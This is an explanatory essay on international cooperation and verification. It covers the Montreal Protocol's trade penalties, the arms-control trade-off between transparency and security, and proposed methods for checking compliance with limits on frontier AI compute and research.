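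The Montreal Protocol has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

### The tipping point

A trade penalty can change the outcome of the ten-country example. Suppose that members commit to cutting, whatever others do, and that each outsider loses 1 in trade for every member. If *m* countries have already joined, another country gets 4(*m* + 1) − 10 if it joins and 4*m* − *m* if it stays out. Joining is better when *m* is greater than 6.

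| Countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no trade penalty | Payoff from staying out, with trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| 7 | 22 | 28 | 21 |
| 9 | 30 | 36 | 27 |

Without the penalty, a country always does better by staying out. With it, a country does better by staying out until seven others have joined, and by joining after that. The example then has two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. Even a group of three would break up. Each member gets 2, but one that left would get 8 from the other two countries' cuts and lose 2 in trade, for a total of 6.

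Barrett notes that cutting emissions under such a treaty is still a prisoner's dilemma, while joining it resembles a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. The difficulty is getting the first countries to join, which a ratification threshold makes easier. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, the first seven lose nothing by ratifying early. The eighth then gets a payoff of 22 if it ratifies and zero if it doesn't, and once it has joined, the last two gain by joining too.

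It is unclear how much this mechanism contributed to Montreal's success. Barrett argues that the harm from ozone loss was so large, and CFCs so cheap to replace, that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. If so, rich countries were not in a prisoner's dilemma. The trade restrictions mattered mainly because they stopped production from moving abroad and made it costly for poorer countries to stay out. India faced the threat and received the offer of money at the same time, so its decision does not settle the question either.

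### Whether other treaties can copy it

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club*, whose members would adopt strong climate policies and give each other trade advantages denied to outsiders. *Earth stewardship* presents this as a strategy similar to Montreal's. In Nordhaus's best-known version, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members. Because the tariff does not depend on the carbon emitted in making each product, it is simple to calculate and affects everything a non-member exports to the club.

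General tariffs are a less convenient penalty than Montreal's trade ban, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose each member in the example loses 1 for every outside country it penalizes. A country then gains by joining only once eight others have joined. Those eight could each gain 2 by dropping the penalty against the two remaining outsiders, so the outsiders may doubt that it will last. Barrett adds that a penalty has to be severe to work, but governments find severe penalties harder to carry out. A country that considers the climate agreement unfair might also retaliate and start a trade war.

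The European Union has chosen a narrower measure. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge is meant to match what European producers pay for their emissions, and the EU subtracts any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid at home. This gives foreign governments some reason to introduce their own carbon price, since they would then keep money that otherwise goes to Europe.

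A charge of this kind mainly prevents leakage. It protects European steelmakers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, but it does not punish a country for free-riding. If a country sells a tenth of its steel to Europe, the charge applies only to that tenth, and the country may send Europe steel from its cleanest mills and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge is also hard to calculate, because two identical steel beams from the same country can have very different emissions depending on where each mill got its electricity.

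The main objection to copying the Montreal Protocol is that CFCs were cheap to replace. They were used in a fairly narrow range of products, and the companies that made them were well placed to make the substitutes. Fossil fuels power most of the world economy, and oil companies have no obvious advantage in making solar panels. Ozone loss also harms every country, whereas gradual warming may benefit a few.

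The example shows how much the cost matters. The table below keeps the benefit of each cut at 4 and assumes that trade penalties cost members nothing.

| Cost of a cut | Gain per country if all ten cut | Members needed before others want to join (penalty of 1 per member) | Members needed (penalty of 2 per member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | Never enough | 6 |

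When a cut costs 15, full cooperation would still be worth 25 to each country, but the smaller penalty is not enough to achieve it. Expensive cuts need larger penalties, which are the hardest to make believable. Similarly, the more a government expects to gain from frontier AI, the larger the trade losses it would have to face before it joined a treaty limiting the technology.

But a treaty can lower the cost. Andersen's account suggests that nobody knew how cheap substitutes for CFCs would be until companies had a reason to develop them. Solar and wind power have also become much cheaper since Kyoto, so the objection is now weaker for electricity, though it is still strong for aviation and some heavy industry.

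The closest successful copy of the Montreal Protocol is its own Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires countries to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by at least 80% over several decades. Companies developed HFCs to replace CFCs. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment draws on the same fund, and its ban on trading HFCs with non-members begins in 2033. More than 160 countries have ratified it. Chemical companies and some Republican senators pressed the first Trump administration to join, and the United States ratified it in 2022 after a Senate vote of 69 to 27. Many of the same companies again had substitutes to sell, so Kigali is good evidence that Montreal's method works for other industrial gases but weaker evidence that it would work for coal.

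Barrett therefore favours keeping Paris and adding smaller agreements that each cover one gas or industry. For instance, aluminium producers could agree on a clean production standard, and members could refuse to buy from countries that did not adopt it. He is not convinced that such agreements would meet the Paris targets, but he thinks they have a better chance than another attempt to limit all emissions at once.

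## Why verification is hard: proving compliance without exposing secrets

Scientists noticed the illegal emissions of CFC-11 by sampling the air, without entering any factories. Secret weapons programmes are rarely so easy to detect. *Verification* is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. For weapons, it often requires sending inspectors into the other side's factories and bases. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

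*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this conflict the *transparency-security trade-off* and argues that it is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to hold back. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, so the explanation must also cover why states refuse to do this.

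### A model of the trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. They bargain in rounds:

1. The monitoring state either acts against its rival, for instance by attacking or building up its own forces, or offers it a share of whatever they are disputing.
2. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors, and whether to accept the offer.
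3. If it accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and has only a small chance of succeeding in any one round.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out, and the newly armed state can demand better offers. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect it.

Under a deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers as long as it sees no cheating. Both sides can gain because neither has to pay for an arms race or a war. Their combined gain is the surplus, and the threat of losing it is what deters cheating. A deal can deter cheating if:

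**chance that cheating comes to light × surplus ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of arming**

In symbols, and ignoring any preference for earlier rewards over later ones:

**[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k***

Here *λ* is the chance that arming succeeds in a given round, *τ* the chance that the monitoring state detects a failed attempt, *S* the surplus, *G* the gain from success and *k* the cost of arming. Success also reveals the cheating, so *λ* appears on the left as well.

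Suppose that arming has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 100, an attempt costs 1 and the surplus is 20. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. If the monitoring state detects cheating with probability *τ*, the expected penalty is (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) × 20. This reaches 9 when *τ* is about 39%, so the monitoring state must detect cheating at least that often.

The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. That state could always expel the inspectors and arm, which is worth 9 to it, so it will not accept less than 9 of the surplus. This leaves at most 11 for the monitoring state. If the monitoring state could gain more than 11 by using what its inspectors had learned to attack, no division of the surplus would satisfy both.

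Suppose inspections that detect more than 30% of cheating would reveal enough to endanger the inspected state, but inspections that detect less than 39% are too weak to deter cheating. The two states then can't reach a deal, although both would be better off with one.

The table changes one number at a time. It assumes that spies and satellites alone would detect 15% of cheating, and keeps the safe limit at 30% for simplicity.

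| Change to the example | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | No deal |
| Arming succeeds 5% of the time | 16% | Deal with inspections |
| Arming succeeds 20% of the time | 94% | No deal |
| Success is worth 50 | 11% | Deal without inspections |
| The surplus is 40 | 14% | Deal without inspections |
| The surplus is 10 | 89% | No deal |

In the model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspections were frequent and thorough enough, the monitoring state would notice secret arming as soon as it began, so the cheater would gain nothing over arming openly. Fear of cheating therefore prevents a deal only when thorough inspections are dangerous.

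The model leaves out false alarms, which make agreements harder to keep because a state may punish a rival that has done nothing wrong. It also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain, which real governments often misjudge.

Several things make the trade-off between verification and secrecy worse. Small weapons that a state can build quickly require more intrusive searches. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb-grade uranium and plutonium by watching a few large plants, but to check a ban only on assembling bombs, they might have to search many military bases. A limit of zero warheads is also harder to check than a limit of 100, because ten hidden warheads matter much more if the other side has none. A government that keeps more secrets also has more to lose from any inspection.

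### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The naval powers limited their large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, and none of them had to admit inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty did not think small violations mattered much.

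The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that built civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could probably have dealt with both problems. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even French officials, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted the system had worked.

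Britain refused to accept such inspections at home because they would have shown how weak it was. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the minister in charge of the navy feared France would lose faith in the promise if it saw the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

This is good evidence for the trade-off, because the same governments reached different results for different weapons in the same period. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the negotiation records of an alternative explanation, that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

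### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials concluded it must be hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

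Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime.

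American officials had reason to want thorough inspections, because spies and satellites had not fully uncovered Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept most of its biological weapons programme secret for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Koblentz found a good deal of evidence against the common alternative explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and none for it. Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman reply that the American-led Iraq Survey Group did establish this after the invasion, at modest cost. But the group operated in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power. A clean report might also not have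 satisfied an American government that wanted him gone.

### Satellites and the first missile limits

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, and allow extensive inspections to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials did not really want them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn the characteristics of American warheads. Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two sides agreed to limit missile launchers without any inspections.

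Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which could count underground silos and missile submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so American analysts struggled to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground.

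Both changes made inspections less necessary, and the case does not show which mattered more. The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to refuse a freeze in 1964: it would have locked in the American lead. By 1972 the Soviets had largely caught up.

### The INF Treaty's inspections

Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty's 1987 ban on medium-range missiles, because the missiles were small enough to travel on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would look for weaknesses in its other weapons.

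The American government then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics in Washington called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage while the missile stayed in its canister. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile without learning much about the permitted one. The Soviet side watched closely how much the scanner revealed, and later complained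 that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, which he called "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think inspections would embarrass the generals but do little to weaken the country. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude that how severe the trade-off is depends partly on what governments believe they need to keep secret, and that these beliefs can change.

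Besides the scanner, the Soviet leadership had changed since 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce tension with the West, which may be why he was willing to see inspections as harmless. The INF Treaty is therefore good evidence that clever inspection methods can make a deal safer, but weaker evidence that they can produce a deal between governments that do not already want one.

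Negotiators have also protected secrets by limiting inspections. The INF Treaty's inspections ended after a set period, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, where an inspector might have gathered information useful for an air strike.

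States can also leave verification to a neutral body, which in principle reports only whether a country is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for civilian nuclear programmes. But both sides have to trust the body to report accurately on compliance and keep everything else secret, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that the UN's inspectors would do so.

### Nuclear test bans

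Seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear test from far away, but in the early 1960s they could not always tell one from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union accepted a few visits in principle but feared the inspectors would spy. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. They could not agree on a number, so the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

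Although the Soviet Union objected to some inspections, it accepted those in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which inspectors would not visit Soviet territory or see Soviet military secrets.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the US Senate still had not approved the treaty during the Reagan administration because of arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Egel and Vaynman cite such joint experiments as an example of how governments can change their minds about how much monitoring they need.

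The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 states have signed it, but it is not in force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Its worldwide network of sensors already operates, but on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty takes effect.

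Even so, the nuclear powers have mostly stopped testing. The United States last tested in 1992. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that China last tested in 1996, India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2017.

This moratorium is now under strain. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions, and that a different department is responsible for testing warheads. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Trump has accused both Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny.

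The most specific American accusation is that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association describes the data from the treaty's sensors and other seismic networks as inconclusive. A prompt visit to the site might have settled the question, but nobody had the right to make one.

Governments are trying to close this gap in two ways. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground space muffles the shock (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The United States has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites,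 according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Meanwhile, a lack of money threatens the existing sensor network (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

The nuclear test moratorium has probably lasted without inspections because the United States has little to gain from breaking it. It carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and already has the data. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who expect that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and have a chance to catch up. China has tested far less often, so it would have more to learn from a secret test, which makes American suspicion harder to dispel.

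### Why some dual-use technologies are harder to limit

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features matter most. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more likely inspectors are to come across unrelated secrets.

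Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies from the past few centuries. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with few obstacles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
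| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Narrow limits, sometimes with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish because only inspectors can tell what an enrichment plant is making. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other industries and military bases, so a visit reveals little about a country's army. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections to steal nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in Moscow confirming that West Germany was not building a bomb.

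Vaynman and Volpe call the last category in the table the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but could not find a way to prove it. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration concluded that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that inspecting satellites could expose sensitive information. Further talks in the 1980s also failed.

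In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Hostility between the two governments cannot easily explain why only one of the negotiations succeeded.

The theory is less convincing as a general law. The dead zone contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe had to use their own judgment to classify each technology. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support, even though states agreed to it, because they consider it badly flawed by its lack of verification. If an agreement in the dead zone counts as support whenever it is hard to verify, few agreements could count against the theory.

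Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors may be unable to tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, and states will hesitate to allow that because they will use AI in so many ways. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they build, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done. Their argument is mainly about software and applies less clearly to chips and data centres.

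### Other explanations for failed arms control

Many historians blame domestic politics. A legislature may refuse to ratify a treaty the president wants, or generals may resist any limit on their forces. Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes are often about verification. In the United States, opponents of arms control typically said that the proposed monitoring would not catch Soviet cheating, while supporters thought it was good enough. If thorough inspections had been safe, the two governments could have agreed to enough inspection to satisfy the most suspicious senators.

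This reply holds only if the opponents meant what they said. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an agreement today without a significant part of Congress objecting that the concessions were not worth it. Better inspections would not satisfy people who object to the limits themselves.

States may also hold out for a better deal. Weisiger points out that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand something in return. For instance, Russian officials might want to keep nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Governments also feel little urgency until something frightens them, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Weisiger therefore thinks verification is not yet the main obstacle for today's great powers.

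Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty that preserves its lead. That is reasonable for the stronger side, but the weaker side has to agree too. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a freeze while it was behind, and Vaynman and Volpe say that China now seems unwilling to consider limits until it catches up with the United States. A rising power may expect better terms if it waits, whatever inspections the other side offers.

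A more pessimistic view is that rivals want incompatible things. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so they have no shared idea of stability to write into a treaty. Trachtenberg quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain, for example, but neither country needs one. Trachtenberg also cites a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, and the large Soviet missile build-up after the 1972 ABM Treaty.

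However, states can benefit from an agreement without sharing political goals, as long as they prefer it to the cost and danger of competing without one. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty at a time of high tension, while the Soviet Union was violating earlier agreements. For example, it had built a large radar station at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty and did not resolve the American complaints until 1989.

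Political explanations better account for when governments negotiate seriously. Neither Gorbachev's rise nor the shock of the Cuban crisis had much to do with inspection methods. But the difficulty of verification explains much better than politics why rivals already in negotiations limited battleships but not bombers, or missiles but not anti-satellite weapons.

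## How limits on AI development could be checked

Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspecting AI mainly concern software, but software runs on chips, which inspectors can count. To check a limit on AI development, governments would want to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they are computing and what research people are doing.

The number and location of chips are easier to check because few companies make them. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71% of the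 world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

Computation and research leave fewer traces. The same chip can train a new model or do *inference*, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. Research may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

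The table compares the main methods. Its last column draws mostly on two surveys of the field, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What inspectors see | What it can prove | What it exposes | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip registries | Serial numbers, sales, deliveries | How many chips exist and who bought them | Companies' customers and plans | Yes, if manufacturers cooperate |
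| Satellite and power data | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | That a large data centre exists | Very little | Yes, for large sites |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips and cables | That declared chips are where they should be | The site's layout and security | Yes |
| Devices that check declared work | Electrical signals, or fingerprints of data | That chips did only the declared work | Very little, if the design works | No, only prototypes |
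| Interviews and whistleblowers | Testimony | That a secret site or project exists | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but of unknown reliability |

### Counting the chips

To work out how many chips are missing, inspectors start with manufacturers' records of every chip made. They then subtract the chips that states declare and the ones that owners can show they scrapped.

Public data already give a rough count of how many AI chips companies own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. The data come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It leaves out smuggled chips and unsold stock, and does not track where chips are.

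Suppose that factories have made 20 million chips, each as powerful as an H100. States declare that they hold 19 million and prove that they scrapped another 600,000, so 400,000, or 2%, are missing. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that rate. Each chip could then do about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and the missing chips together could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷. That is about 60 times as many operations as OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took to train in 2022.

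Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a set size, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations depending on the agreement. The table shows how few missing chips it would take to exceed these limits.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 0.016% |
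| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 1.6% |

A chip count accurate to within 1% would rule out a secret 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations, but not a year-long run of the same size, which needs only about a quarter as many chips. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ operations would require a count accurate to within about one chip in 6,000.

Estimates from financial reports are far less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100s. Inspectors would therefore need manufacturers' records of each chip. Even then, a missing chip may be broken or lost, and a state that was cheating would still have to bring the missing chips together, or at least connect them, and find power for them. If the production records are complete, the number of missing chips is therefore an upper limit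 on what a state could be hiding.

Once chips are on a register, spot checks can show whether they have moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one version, in which an inspector asks an owner at short notice to send back particular chips. If 1% of the registered chips had moved, a request for 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one moved chip. But spot checks cannot find chips that were never on the register.

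### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the other state's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building that size. They cite a test of image-recognition software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

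Satellites could therefore miss sites that are large enough to break the lower limits. At the speeds assumed above, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁴ in three days. Electricity records can help, but paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

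For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a state can hide only the chips it had before the agreement began. Those chips become less useful as they wear out, although better algorithms could partly make up for that.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. They also reveal little about what the chips are computing.

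One fairly simple remedy, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections are good enough for sending text to users but too slow for the huge amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the limit by examining the cables, without seeing the code.

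Owners could also account for their chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 98% of that time, a hidden training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about four years on the remaining 4,800 chip-hours a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take less than five months.

The harder problem is to confirm the declared work without seeing the model, the data or the code. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, propose a system that works roughly like this:

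1. Equipment in the data centre computes a short digital fingerprint of the data and code it handles, and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, but any change to the data would produce a different one.
2. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints to check.
3. The owner sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
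4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the result.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if a cluster's owner misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

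Each side also has to trust the equipment that makes the fingerprints. Some AI chips already have security features that could make them. But Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so adding new features would raise suspicions, and it would also take years. Separate devices could be simpler and might take only months to build.

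Cankaya and colleagues have designed such a device for the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Optical splitters let the owner watch everything the device sends to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would stop the results of secret work from leaving through those connections, but it would not prevent the work inside the building. Somebody would still have to make sure the results had no other way out.

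Sensors could provide a separate check. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. Software was trained only on current readings from permitted work, then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

This result is promising, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a very small model. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. The system also depends on good recordings of permitted work, and if these are faulty, it can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

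Larger trials have begun. Amodo, the engineering company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips. It says another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. Both companies have an interest in the idea's success, so published results from the test site will be better evidence than their optimism.

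Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around both built-in features and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

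### Interviews, whistleblowers and restricted research

If an agreement also restricted research, inspectors would have to rely more on information from people. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the plants they visit.

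Governments can also pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist who exposes a secret state project risks far more than a banker who reports fraud, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the scientist and their whole family.

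How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose a hidden project has 200 staff, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. This falls to 18% if the staff are more loyal or more frightened and each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, or if the individual chance stays at 1% but AI does most of the work and only 20 people are involved. Scher expects AI to take over much of this research, which would make whistleblowers less useful and secret projects easier to run at the same time.

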